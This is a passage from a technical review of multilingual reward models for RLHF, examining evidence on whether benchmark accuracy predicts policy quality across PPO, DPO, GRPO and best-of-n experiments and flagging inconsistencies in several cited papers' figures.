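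Over-optimisation was probably rare in these runs because they were short. PPO ran for 3,000 steps but trained only the critic for the first 2,000, so the policy got 1,000 updates on batches of 32. Best-of-64 moves the output by at most 3.2 nats, whereas Coste and colleagues went to 8.4 nats when they were looking for over-optimisation. In the table, the reward models that moved the policy furthest tended to give the highest win rates, as one would expect if most runs stopped while quality was still rising. PPO had hardly begun to improve the Russian policies, which GPT-4 gave win rates of 50.0% to 52.5%. The same reward models reached 62.8% to 70.2% when they picked the best of 64 Russian summaries.

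The experiment shows that a foreign reward model can modestly improve a policy, but not whether the same reward model would remain safe in a run several times as long.

### The same preferences in five languages

In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, different people rated different summaries in each language, so the reward models differed in more than language. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, avoided this by machine-translating the same 86,000 English preference pairs, taken from five existing datasets, into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained two reward models on each version, one from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and one from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. More than half of the pairs in the pool they drew from were labelled by ArmoRM, an existing English reward model, rather than by people.

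On translated versions of RewardBench, the English reward model was more accurate on average than the target-language one in all four languages. It led by 4.3 to 6.0 points with Llama and 2.6 to 4.3 with Qwen.

Hong and colleagues then tested whether this lead carried over to a policy. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated four responses to each of 10,000 translated prompts, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. They trained the policy on those pairs with DPO for one epoch, with β at 0.1. They then used GPT-4o to compare the policy's answers to 805 translated prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's, and averaged the results over five runs. The policy trained on pairs labelled by the English reward model did better in Spanish, Italian and Korean, and tied in Chinese.

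With everything else held constant, the more accurate reward model produced the better policy in three of the four languages. This is fairly direct evidence for the usual expectation that better reward models produce better policies. The design is also closer to current practice than that of the older summarisation experiment, since it used an instruction-tuned chat model, general requests and the policy's own responses.

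The size of the gain is less certain. In their introduction, Hong and colleagues report an average win-rate increase of 9.5% across the four languages. In their results, they report a maximum increase of 9.3 percentage points over the untrained policy, in Spanish. An average can't exceed the maximum, so the two figures can't both be in percentage points. The 9.5% might be a relative increase, but they do not say so. The 9.3-point figure is safer because they tie it to a particular language and comparison. Both figures describe the gain over the untrained policy, which is larger than the gain from using the English reward model instead of the target-language one.

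Hong and colleagues also don't say whether the Llama or the Qwen versions of the reward models labelled the pairs used to train the policies, which rules out a precise comparison between points of accuracy and points of win rate.

### What the Chinese average hides

The breakdown by category helps explain the tie in Chinese, which is surprising because the English reward model led there by 2.8 points with Qwen and 4.6 with Llama, about as much as in the other languages. The table shows the English reward model's accuracy minus that of the target-language reward model, in percentage points.

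| Language and base model | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean, Llama | +0.2 | +0.6 | +3.4 | +12.9 | +4.3 |
| Korean, Qwen | +2.3 | −1.6 | +4.5 | +12.2 | +4.3 |
| Chinese, Llama | −14.0 | +4.1 | +1.4 | +26.7 | +4.6 |
| Chinese, Qwen | −11.1 | +3.1 | +2.5 | +16.9 | +2.8 |

On ordinary chat in Chinese, the English reward model scored 11 to 14 points lower than the Chinese one. With Llama, it ranked 54.7% of the chat pairs correctly, not much better than guessing. It had the higher average because it was far better at mathematics and code. Without the Reasoning category, the Chinese reward model would have had the higher average with both base models, by about two to three points.

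The 805 test prompts were general instructions, which are more like the Chat category than the mathematics and code. A team choosing a reward model for a Chinese assistant by the average would have expected a clear improvement, and a team looking only at Chat would have expected a loss, but the result was a tie.

The Korean results are harder to explain. With Llama, reasoning accounts for about three-quarters of the English reward model's lead in Korean, and the two reward models were level on chat. Yet the English reward model gave the better Korean policy. Perhaps its extra accuracy on reasoning and safety helped with some of the 805 prompts, or perhaps the reward models differed on Qwen's own responses in ways the benchmark pairs didn't show. For the Korean team, even accuracy on the relevant benchmark category is only a rough guide to how good the policy will be.

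The English advantage may also be temporary. Hong and colleagues repeated the accuracy test with reward models built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but did not report training any policies with them. The English reward model's lead over the one trained on the test language fell to about one point in Italian, Korean and Chinese, and in Spanish the Spanish reward model was 0.9 points ahead. The Spanish reward model was also the most accurate of the five on the Chinese test, scoring 73.2% to the English one's 70.7%. The English reward model was still weak on Chinese chat, where it scored 55.0% and the Chinese one scored 67.9%.

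Hong and colleagues think an English reward model does better on Korean or Chinese text because training on English disturbs the base model least. They gave each reward model the same passage in five languages and measured how similar its internal representations of the five versions were. The English reward model stayed closest to the base model, while the others, especially the Korean one, tended to represent all five languages more alike. They argue that the base model's representations already capture the languages well and are worth preserving.

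Machine translation is a competing explanation. Only the English reward model learned from original text, and translation can easily damage a proof or code, which would hurt Reasoning most. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because nobody wrote or compared responses directly in Korean or Chinese. A team with thousands of judgments made directly in Korean could get a different result.

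One result supports the idea that a reward model can go wrong specifically in the language it was trained on. The Qwen reward model trained on Chinese ranked 76.4% of the Spanish reasoning pairs and 76.7% of the Italian ones correctly, but only 61.3% of the Chinese ones. The English reward model scored 78.2% on the same Chinese pairs, so they weren't impossible to rank. The Chinese training text seems to have taught the reward model something misleading that applied only to Chinese. This supports Wu and colleagues' explanation better than their own word counts do, though it comes from a benchmark and not from a policy.

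### A near-tie on the benchmark

Anugraha and colleagues ran a newer and larger experiment of this kind. They labelled 78,223 response pairs in 69 languages, once with mR3-Qwen3-14B and once with Nemotron-Multilingual-49B, and used DPO to train Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct on each set of labels. About 56% of the pairs used prompts from Aya (a human-written multilingual dataset), 42% used prompts from M-RewardBench, and 3% were mathematics problems.

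The two reward models nearly tied on M-RewardBench, but mR3's average over four benchmarks was about four points higher. If that average predicted the outcome, mR3 would have given the better policy.

| Policy | Win rate, 23 languages | INCLUDE (knowledge) | M-IMO (maths) | MT-AIME2024 (maths) | MT-MATH100 (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 39.1 | 65.0 | 40.2 | 60.8 | 90.5 |
| DPO with Nemotron | 47.0 | 66.1 | 42.4 | 63.4 | 90.5 |
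| DPO with mR3 | 45.2 | 68.8 | 44.0 | 65.9 | 92.1 |

The win rates come from m-ArenaHard-v2.0, a set of 500 difficult requests in each of 23 languages. Both policies improved a lot on these requests, but the Nemotron policy improved more. The difference of 1.8 points is small, though the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. The mR3 policy was ahead on general knowledge and on every mathematics test, by 1.6 to 2.7 points.

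On M-RewardBench, Nemotron was more accurate than mR3 on Chat, at 93.0% against 88.1%, while mR3 was ahead on Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning. These differences cancelled out in the average, but they matched the results of training: Nemotron produced the better policy on open-ended requests and mR3 the better one on mathematics. Together with the Chinese tie, this suggests choosing a reward model by its accuracy on the kind of request users will make. It also suggests that a test such as MM-Eval, where mR3 was ten points ahead, is less decisive for a general assistant than the test's good record on olympiad mathematics implied.

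This comparison covers only two reward models, which differed in size, training data and design as well as in accuracy. GPT-4.1-mini was also both the judge and the model whose answers the policies had to beat, and its answer always came first in the comparison. Anugraha and colleagues note that judges tend to favour the first answer. This probably lowered every win rate, but it affected both policies, so it is unlikely to explain which of them won. However, if Nemotron's labels happened to favour the same style as GPT-4.1-mini, they would produce a higher win rate without making the answers more useful. On English requests alone, the order reversed, with 57.3% for mR3 and 56.2% for Nemotron, but those confidence intervals overlap almost completely.

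### When languages have little text

All the languages in the experiments by Wu and colleagues and Hong and colleagues have plenty of text on the web. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, studied languages that don't, though their aim was safety and they did not compare reward models. They machine-translated an English dataset about helpful and harmless answers into nine languages, including Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the result, trained one reward model on the preferences in all ten languages, and then continued training with PPO.

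They tested each model with malicious requests, translated the answers back into English and had GPT-4 classify them as harmful, harmless or irrelevant. The harmful rate is the share of relevant answers that were harmful.

| Model | Harmful rate, high-resource (%) | Harmful rate, low-resource (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| After fine-tuning | 57.4 | 70.6 |
| After fine-tuning and PPO | 66.0 | 78.0 |

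In Shen and colleagues' experiments, PPO started from the fine-tuned model and made it worse in both high-resource and low-resource languages. In the low-resource languages, it undid about three-quarters of the improvement from fine-tuning. The share of relevant answers also fell during PPO, from 37.8% to 33.8% in high-resource languages and from 28.2% to 23.6% in low-resource ones. Shen and colleagues compare each method with the original model instead, so PPO seems to help in high-resource languages and do almost nothing in low-resource ones.

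Their figures for the high-resource reductions are each three points too large. For PPO, for example, they give 14.4 points, but 77.4 minus 66.0 is 11.4. They appear to have mistakenly subtracted from the low-resource starting rate of 80.4%.

The reward model may be at fault, since it learned from machine translations into languages such as Kamba that translation systems handle badly. But Shen and colleagues did not report its accuracy or try a better one, and PPO can fail for other reasons, including poor settings. The measurements are also unreliable, since about three-quarters of the low-resource answers were irrelevant and dropped out of the harmful rate. Shen and colleagues think the main obstacle lies in pretraining, because Llama 2 had seen so little text in these languages. If they are right, a better reward model wouldn't have helped much, because a model that can hardly write Kamba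 produces few good answers for training to reinforce.

Meta's own chat version of Llama 2, which also went through RLHF, did much better, with harmful rates of 35.6% in high-resource languages and 57.0% in low-resource ones. The gain was almost twice as large in the high-resource languages, so the gap between the two groups is not limited to one small experiment. Meta did not disclose which languages its safety data covered.

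### One reward model, several outcomes

As the first section described, Dang and colleagues kept the reward model fixed, changed the optimisation method, and got a better policy from RLOO than from DPO. Their results show how much the policy can vary under one reward model, but they can't show how much a better reward model would help.

The languages in the training data also mattered, especially for RLOO. Replacing 50,000 English prompts with 50,000 prompts spread over five languages increased the policy's margin of wins over losses against the starting model by 11.1 points under RLOO and 2.0 under DPO. These margins are averaged over 23 languages.

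RLOO also transferred better than DPO to languages outside the training data. After training on five languages, the RLOO policy won 54.9% of comparisons in the other 18 and the DPO policy won 43.3%. Dang and colleagues report this advantage as up to 8.3% in their introduction, but their results give a difference of 11.6 points.

They attribute the advantage to online training, but the two training setups also differed in other ways. The DPO pairs came from other models, so the policy was never trained on its own mistakes. The KL penalty was 0.5 for DPO and 0.01 for RLOO, which left the RLOO policy much freer to move away from the reference model. Hong and colleagues used DPO on the policy's own responses, which may be a reasonable compromise, but nobody has compared all three methods with the same multilingual reward model.

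More data helped DPO, whose win rate rose from 47.0% to 50.2% in the largest run, which used 230,000 prompts in 23 languages. In the same run, the RLOO policy got markedly worse after half an epoch. Dang and colleagues suspect over-optimisation, and suggest that more languages and prompts gave the policy more cases where the reward model was unreliable. The 53.4% win rate they report for RLOO comes from the best checkpoint, so it doesn't reflect the decline.

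The length of the run alone may explain the decline. The large run began to decline after half an epoch of its 230,000 prompts, or 115,000 prompts. The smaller runs went through 50,000 prompts twice and stopped at 100,000, so they might also have declined if they had continued. Because the experiment used only one reward model, it cannot show whether a more accurate one would have delayed the decline.

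## Comparisons across many reward models

Comparing two reward models, such as Nemotron and mR3, can't show which of their differences mattered. With fifteen or twenty reward models, a researcher can plot accuracy against the quality of the resulting policies and see whether there is a trend, how strong it is, and how many models don't fit it.

A correlation between reward model accuracy and policy quality can still mislead. Larger reward models, and those built on stronger base models, tend to be more accurate, but they might produce better policies for some other reason. Including a few very bad reward models, which fail both on the benchmark and in training, also creates a strong correlation, even if the benchmark can't rank the good ones that most teams are choosing among.

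### A benchmark of cultural knowledge

The main multilingual comparison comes from *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper introduces CARB, a benchmark of 8,576 items covering ten cultures, including Korean, each tied to one language. Each item has a prompt and four responses, only one of them right, so guessing would give 25%. The items fall into four domains: everyday cultural knowledge (2,080), values (2,496), idioms and other language use (2,000) and safety (2,000).

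Outside the safety domain, the researchers produced the right answers by giving strong language models a reference text about the relevant culture. They produced the wrong answers by giving models a text about a different culture, such as American customs for a question about China. The labels are somewhat noisy. The main text reports over 80% agreement among human annotators, but the appendix reports 72% for the right answers and 81% for the wrong ones.

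Zhang and colleagues then used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model, against each of 17 reward models. The 15,000 training prompts were in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. GPT-4o rated the resulting policies' answers from 1 to 10 on BLEnD, a benchmark about everyday life in different cultures, and OMGEval, a set of open-ended multilingual questions.

CARB accuracy predicted these ratings well, but M-RewardBench accuracy did not. A linear relation with CARB accuracy explained more than 60% of the variation in ratings on both test sets (r² > 0.6). For M-RewardBench, r² was below 0.1 and not statistically significant. The table shows five of the 17 reward models.

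| Reward model | M-RewardBench (%) | CARB (%) | BLEnD rating | OMGEval rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 91.7 | 70.3 | 4.81 | 6.87 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 88.5 | 56.7 | 4.05 | 4.07 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 83.8 | 67.4 | 5.12 | 7.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | 79.8 | 61.8 | 4.98 | 7.04 |
| RM-Gemma-7B | 69.9 | 45.3 | 3.02 | 4.03 |

The small Skywork model was among the best on M-RewardBench, where it scored almost 19 points higher than RM-Gemma-7B. Yet the policy trained with it did almost as badly on OMGEval as the one trained with RM-Gemma-7B. On CARB, the small Skywork model ranked among the lower-scoring models.

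The published figures probably overstate the contrast between the two benchmarks. The reward model ArmoRM appears twice in the results, and the second entry looks like a mistake because it scores 65.7% on CARB but 31.0% on M-RewardBench, well below chance. Without this entry, M-RewardBench's r² rises from 0.02 to 0.35 on BLEnD, which is statistically significant, and from 0.04 to 0.23 on OMGEval, which narrowly misses significance. CARB's r² stays at about 0.67 on BLEnD and 0.66 on OMGEval.

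But nearly all of this improvement for M-RewardBench comes from three weak reward models, which come last on both benchmarks. Among the other 13, M-RewardBench's r² is 0.06 on BLEnD and 0.01 on OMGEval, compared with about 0.49 on both for CARB. It can therefore identify a bad reward model but is almost no help in choosing among decent ones, at least for this kind of task.

BLEnD and OMGEval test cultural knowledge more than general instruction-following. Half of M-RewardBench is mathematics and code, so it was unlikely to predict scores on them. The result might be different for a Korean assistant that mostly drafts emails and explains homework. Zhang and colleagues also built CARB, the benchmark that did well in their test, and it overlaps with the experiment. Its knowledge questions and the training prompts both draw on MANGO, a collection of statements about different cultures, and GPT-4o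 helped to write CARB's prompts and also graded the policies.

Size could also explain part of the correlation. The two largest of the 17 reward models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, have the two highest CARB scores, and both produced good policies.

### Conflicting ranks

Zhang and colleagues also ran a best-of-16 experiment with 20 reward models and four policy models. The test sets were BLEnD, OMGEval and INCLUDE, which consists of multiple-choice questions that require regional knowledge. For each combination of policy model and test set, they ranked the reward models by the quality of the answers they selected, and compared this ranking with each benchmark's ranking. They report strong correlations for CARB and weak ones for M-RewardBench.

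The detailed results don't support such a clear contrast. The quality of a reward model's selections can't depend on which benchmark they are compared with, yet the paper prints two conflicting sets of ranks. For instance, when Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B picked answers from Gemma 2 9B on BLEnD, it ranked seventh of 20 in the table for CARB and last in the table for M-RewardBench. The next table shows the average rank correlation over the 12 combinations, first as published and then with the same set of ranks for both benchmarks.

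| Ranks of the selected answers | CARB | M-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| From the CARB table, for both | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| From the M-RewardBench table, for both | 0.16 | 0.27 |

The ranks from the CARB table look more plausible, since they put the oldest and smallest reward models near the bottom more consistently. With these ranks, CARB's lead is less than half the published one. The lead may be even smaller, because two of the paper's results for INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B conflict. The M-RewardBench ranking puts it sixteenth of 20, but elsewhere the paper gives it 90.4% on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of M-RewardBench, level with the top model. Moving it near the top raises M-RewardBench's average from 0.49 to about 0.58. The GRPO results are therefore the better evidence for CARB.

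### Votes from users in many languages

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human votes to measure policy quality in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models each picked preferred and rejected responses. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs. Finally, they put the nine resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes.

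The effects were modest. The starting model had a rating of 1,178, and the nine policies ranged from 1,172 to 1,216. On the usual Elo scale, the 44-point gap between the best and worst policies means that the best would beat the worst about 56% of the time. Four of the nine policies rated slightly below the starting model, though within the margin of error. Bigger reward models did not reliably produce better policies. The policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model rated 31 points above the one trained with the 20-billion-parameter version, and the policy trained with the largest reward model, Nemotron-4-340B, had the lowest rating of the nine.

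Frick and colleagues built a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, to find out what would have predicted these ratings. One part has 16,038 earlier Chatbot Arena votes on answers from 20 leading models, in over 121 languages. About 55% of the votes are on English prompts and 338 are on Korean ones. The other part has 2,555 prompts from tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction-following, each with 32 responses that a program could mark right or wrong.

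Simple pairwise accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.77. Accuracy on the right-or-wrong part predicted less well. How well a reward model reproduced the overall ranking of the 20 models had almost no relation to the outcome. Scores on the English RewardBench correlated negatively, but Frick and colleagues had deliberately picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, so this shows only that RewardBench couldn't rank the best ones.

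With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many metrics and categories, so the best of them will look better than it is. The two winning reward models, both called Athene, share several authors with the paper, although voters didn't know which model they were judging. Still, this is the only one of these comparisons in which ordinary users decided which policy was better, and a good part of the benchmark is not in English.

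### Best-of-n winners that failed under PPO

The other comparisons are in English. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished requests from real users. As in CARB, the reward model usually has to find one good response among four. The researchers also had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses to questions from seven tests, including mathematics, code and trivia. The responses came from Tülu 3 8B SFT, the model that Zhang and colleagues later trained. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their results on these tests. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports a similar relation for best-of-n on mathematics and code.

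The results were very different when Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train Tülu 3 8B SFT with PPO. They averaged the scores over nine tests. Before PPO, the model scored 54.1.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 built on Tülu 3, with matching prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 3 weak ones built on Tülu 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
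| 2 built on Tülu 3, with other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| 3 built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and made the best selections from 16 responses, but PPO with them barely improved the policy. Among the nine reward models in the top row, a gap of almost 19 points on the benchmark made no visible difference after PPO, and the one that scored 49.8 gave a slightly better policy than the one that scored 68.7.

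Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is +0.72. It drops to −0.72 without the three weak models, which Malik and colleagues deliberately trained on flipped preferences. A reader could honestly report either figure, but the two would lead a team to opposite choices.

Malik and colleagues attribute the failures to a mismatch between reward model and policy. Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same pretrained model, but different organisations fine-tuned them. Prompts also matter. Two reward models built on Tülu 3 but trained only on a different set of prompts did worse than those whose training data included prompts like the ones used in PPO. Malik and colleagues advise teams to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own model instead of downloading the reward model.

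The 16 responses in the best-of-n test came from the same Tülu model, and the Llama reward models ranked them very well, so this result can't be explained simply by a mismatched reward model misjudging the policy's answers. The problem arose as training changed the policy, or in how PPO used the scores.

It's also unclear how general the problem is. In the GRPO experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the best policy came from a reward model built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, and the Gemma-based Skywork model was close behind. A reward model built on Tülu 3 8B SFT itself came only eighth of 17 on BLEnD and seventh on OMGEval. Unlike PPO with a fixed β, GRPO cancels differences in scale between reward models. That might explain the discrepancy, though the gap remained when Malik and colleagues tried a lower β with the mismatched reward models. In the DPO experiment by Frick and colleagues, an InternLM2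 reward model from an unrelated family came third of nine on a Llama policy, which again suggests that the match matters less for some methods than for PPO.

### Reward models that differ only in their labels

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, removed most of these confounds. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same preference pairs, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. They treated each reward model in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 gold-proxy combinations.

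For each combination, they measured how much of the possible improvement the proxy delivered:

(J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀)).

J is the average gold reward, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy optimised against the proxy, and π* is the policy optimised directly against the gold reward with the same settings. A value of 1 means that π achieves the same average gold reward as π*.

More accurate proxies generally delivered more of the improvement. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, run without a KL penalty. Wen and colleagues call the relation weak because proxies with similar accuracy often gave quite different policies, but it is still clear evidence that accuracy matters when nothing else varies. Randomly flipped labels are a mild kind of error, though. A real reward model may also consistently overrate long answers or a particular dialect, which a policy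 can exploit more easily than random noise.

Wen and colleagues also work out what to expect in the simplest case, where the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise and both follow a normal distribution. If the gold reward has variance σ_r² and the noise has variance σ², then on average a fraction

σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ²)

of any gain in proxy reward is a real gain. The same two variances determine pairwise accuracy, so one can convert accuracy a into this fraction, which equals sin²(180° × (a − 0.5)). At 70% accuracy it is 35%, and at 80% it is 65%. Under these assumptions, the Korean team's new reward model would nearly double the share of the measured improvement that its users actually get.

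The experiments only partly matched this prediction. With the cleanest reward model as gold, the gold reward hardly fell for any proxy as best-of-n sampled more responses. It fell noticeably for nearly every proxy when the gold model was one trained with 15% of its labels flipped, even though some proxies were about as accurate as in the first case.

### Is moderate accuracy better?

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that the best policies came from moderately accurate reward models, not the most accurate ones. They trained three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions in English. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. They saved each reward model at different points in its training, with accuracies of 49–69% for relevance, 64–77% for factuality and 44–70% for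 completeness. They then used each version in PPO and looked for the highest-scoring policy.

This evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Three other reward models, with accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, judged the final policies. They were barely more accurate than the best reward models under test, so a small difference between two policies might be due to judging error. Picking the best result from a large grid of noisy ones also favours the middle of the accuracy range, because more of the reward models are there than at the top.

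The versions differed in more than accuracy. A reward model that trains for longer may also spread its scores more widely, which changes how strongly PPO updates the policy. Chen and colleagues interrupted a run whenever the policy moved too far from its starting point, so reward models with a wider spread may have had less time to improve the policy. Their measurements suggest that the reward scores are part of the explanation. For relevance, the most successful reward model gave higher and more varied rewards than the most accurate one. The pattern isn't consistent, though, because its rewards varied less for factuality.

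Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one dataset, a single reward-model architecture and small models, the largest T5 having under a billion parameters. A more accurate reward model can give a worse policy, as the PPO results from Malik and colleagues show, but Chen and colleagues' experiment is poor evidence that a team should aim for moderate accuracy.

### Choosing test pairs that predict training

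A benchmark seems to predict best when its prompts resemble the task the policy will face. CARB did well on cultural questions. The votes that Frick and colleagues used came from the same website as most of their training prompts and all of their final ratings. Wen and colleagues tested this by dividing RewardBench into categories. With best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics correlated with mathematics results at 0.61, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on the other four categories. This pattern did not hold under PPO, where mathematics accuracy hardly predicted mathematics results (0.15). Wen and colleagues suggest that different types of prompt influence each other during PPO. Prompt similarity still had some effect under PPO, because the overall correlation fell steadily as they rewrote more of the test prompts.

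Giving the reward model more than two responses to compare helps less. CARB and RewardBench 2 both use four, which lowers the score from guessing and leaves more room to separate good reward models from bad ones. Wen and colleagues found that going from two responses per prompt to five raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. When they kept the number of human comparisons fixed, the extra responses did not help significantly under PPO. The votes in Preference Proxy Evaluations each compare only two responses, yet they predicted better than the part of the benchmark with 32 responses per prompt.

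The evidence that a benchmark works better when its responses come from the policy itself is surprisingly weak. When Wen and colleagues replaced RewardBench's responses with ones from the model they were training, the correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n. For PPO it rose from 0.61 to 0.65, which is within the margin of error.

The quality of the responses mattered more than which model wrote them. For best-of-n, the most predictive pairs contained a middling response and a poor one. For PPO, they contained one of the best responses and a middling one, probably because PPO moves the policy further, so the reward model mostly compares good responses. The Korean team should therefore include pairs in which both responses are good, even though annotators find these the hardest to agree on.

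A reward model's average accuracy can also hide a weakness that will affect training. Frick and colleagues found that accuracy in a reward model's weaker categories predicted the votes slightly better than average accuracy did, with a correlation that peaked at 0.80. Their categories were types of prompt, such as mathematics and coding, but the same could well be true of languages. If so, a team training one policy for several languages should look first at the language in which its reward model is least accurate.

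## Why a more accurate reward model can be a worse teacher

In the PPO runs by Malik and colleagues, the three reward models with the highest benchmark scores barely improved the policy. At least two limitations of pairwise accuracy could explain such a result. It doesn't measure the gap between the rewards given to two answers, and it counts a mistake about an answer the policy will never write as much as a mistake about the answer that training favours.

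### How far apart the scores are

Razin and colleagues studied the distance between scores, with proofs and with experiments in English. They define the reward variance for a prompt x as the variance of the reward model's scores over the responses that the current policy writes:

E[(r(x,y) − r̄(x))²],

where r̄(x) is the policy's average score on that prompt. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Compressing them all into a range of a hundredth of a point therefore leaves accuracy unchanged, but reduces the reward variance almost to zero.

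Their main theorem sets a minimum on how long policy gradient training takes (the family of methods that includes PPO and RLOO). For the average reward to rise by a fixed amount, training needs at least a constant times

V^(−1/3),

where V is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The bound applies to the gold reward as well as the proxy, and it holds at any accuracy. If V is close to zero, the policy improves slowly even when the reward model orders every pair correctly.

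The cube root makes the penalty fairly mild, since a thousandfold drop in variance raises the minimum time only tenfold. *ReDit*, a follow-up paper on training with noisy rewards, overstates the penalty by calling the time inversely proportional to the variance. For a simplified policy with one adjustable number per response, the minimum time grows faster than the cube root implies, in inverse proportion to the standard deviation.

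The proof starts from the softmax function, which language models use to turn internal numbers, called logits, into probabilities. If each response i has its own logit, raising that logit changes the average reward at the rate

π_i (r_i − r̄).

The gradient for a response is large only if the policy produces that response fairly often and its score is far from the average. When all the likely responses score about the same, r_i − r̄ is small for them and π_i is small for everything else, so the gradient is small for every response. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives are small too, which the theorem requires because a small gradient could otherwise grow quickly. The policy therefore stays almost where it is, and its gold reward hardly changes.

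Razin and colleagues also prove that a very inaccurate reward model can train a policy faster than a perfectly accurate one. For example, a prompt might have 1,000 possible responses, and a reward model might give one excellent response a high score but order all the others backwards. It would rank only 999 of the 499,500 pairs correctly, or 0.2%. Training would still move quickly towards the excellent response, provided the policy already writes it reasonably often. On the same prompt, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow if the gaps between its scores are tiny. The proof shows only what can happen, and only for the simplified policy. Razin and colleagues stress that fast and slow reward models exist at almost any level of accuracy, so the result is not an argument against accurate ones.

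### An example with three responses

Suppose a policy is equally likely to write three responses, and two reward models score them as follows.

| Response | Gold reward | RM 1 | RM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.51 | 1 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Worst | 0 | 0.49 | 0.1 |

RM 1 orders all three pairs correctly. RM 2 gets two of three, because it ranks the worst response above the middle one.

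A small training step changes each logit in proportion to π_i(r_i − r̄), and changing that logit moves the gold reward at the rate π_i(g_i − ḡ), where g is the gold reward and ḡ its average. Multiplying the two and adding over the responses gives the gain in gold reward per unit of step size:

Σ π_i² (g_i − ḡ)(r_i − r̄).

For RM 1 this is (0.5 × 0.01 + 0 + 0.5 × 0.01)/9, or about 0.001. For RM 2 it is (0.5 × 0.633 + 0 + 0.5 × 0.267)/9, or 0.05. RM 2, the less accurate reward model, therefore improves the policy 45 times as fast.

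More training may not close the gap, because the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves. With β at 0.1, the exact solution under RM 1 gives the best response a probability of 37%, and the average gold reward rises from 0.50 to 0.53. Under RM 2, the best response gets a probability of more than 99.9%. A much lower β would help RM 1, but a team that uses the same β for every reward model would conclude that RM 2 is better.

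### What normalisation changes

GRPO divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which is about 0.008 for RM 1 and 0.45 for RM 2. The gains become 0.136 for RM 1 and 0.111 for RM 2, so the accurate reward model now has the larger gain. When the responses are equally likely, the gain under GRPO depends on the correlation between the proxy and gold rewards within the group, which is 1 for RM 1 and 0.82 for RM 2.

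RM 1 does better here only because its tiny differences are all correct. In a real reward model, differences of a hundredth of a point may be mostly noise, and GRPO would still amplify them. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) describes this problem in image generation. Two popular reward models give almost the same score to every image made from one prompt. Dividing by that small spread makes training optimise for trivial differences, so the scores keep rising while the images get worse. The same could happen with text, though the paper does not test it.

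Razin and colleagues instead sampled 10 responses to each of 500 prompts and normalised each reward model's scores using the mean and standard deviation of all 5,000. This would also remove RM 1's handicap if it gave scores between 0.49 and 0.51 on every prompt. The handicap remains only when a reward model's scores differ a lot between prompts but little between answers to the same prompt. After this normalisation, a reward model's average reward variance is roughly the share of its total score variance that lies within prompts.

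They tried multiplying the rewards in preliminary experiments, but the pattern did not change. They explain that when the true gradient is tiny, a gradient estimated from a few samples is mostly noise, and multiplying the rewards increases the noise along with the gradient.

The size of the gaps between rewards doesn't affect best-of-n or the labels on DPO pairs. For best-of-n, Razin and colleagues prove that no reward model can beat a perfectly accurate one. A Korean team planning to use either method can therefore ignore reward variance and focus on accuracy.

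### Testing it on a policy

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with RLOO. The existing reward model ArmoRM supplied the gold reward. They also trained five proxy reward models on response pairs labelled by ArmoRM. The proxies differed in how many of their training prompts came with the policy's own responses. The remaining prompts came with other models' responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset.

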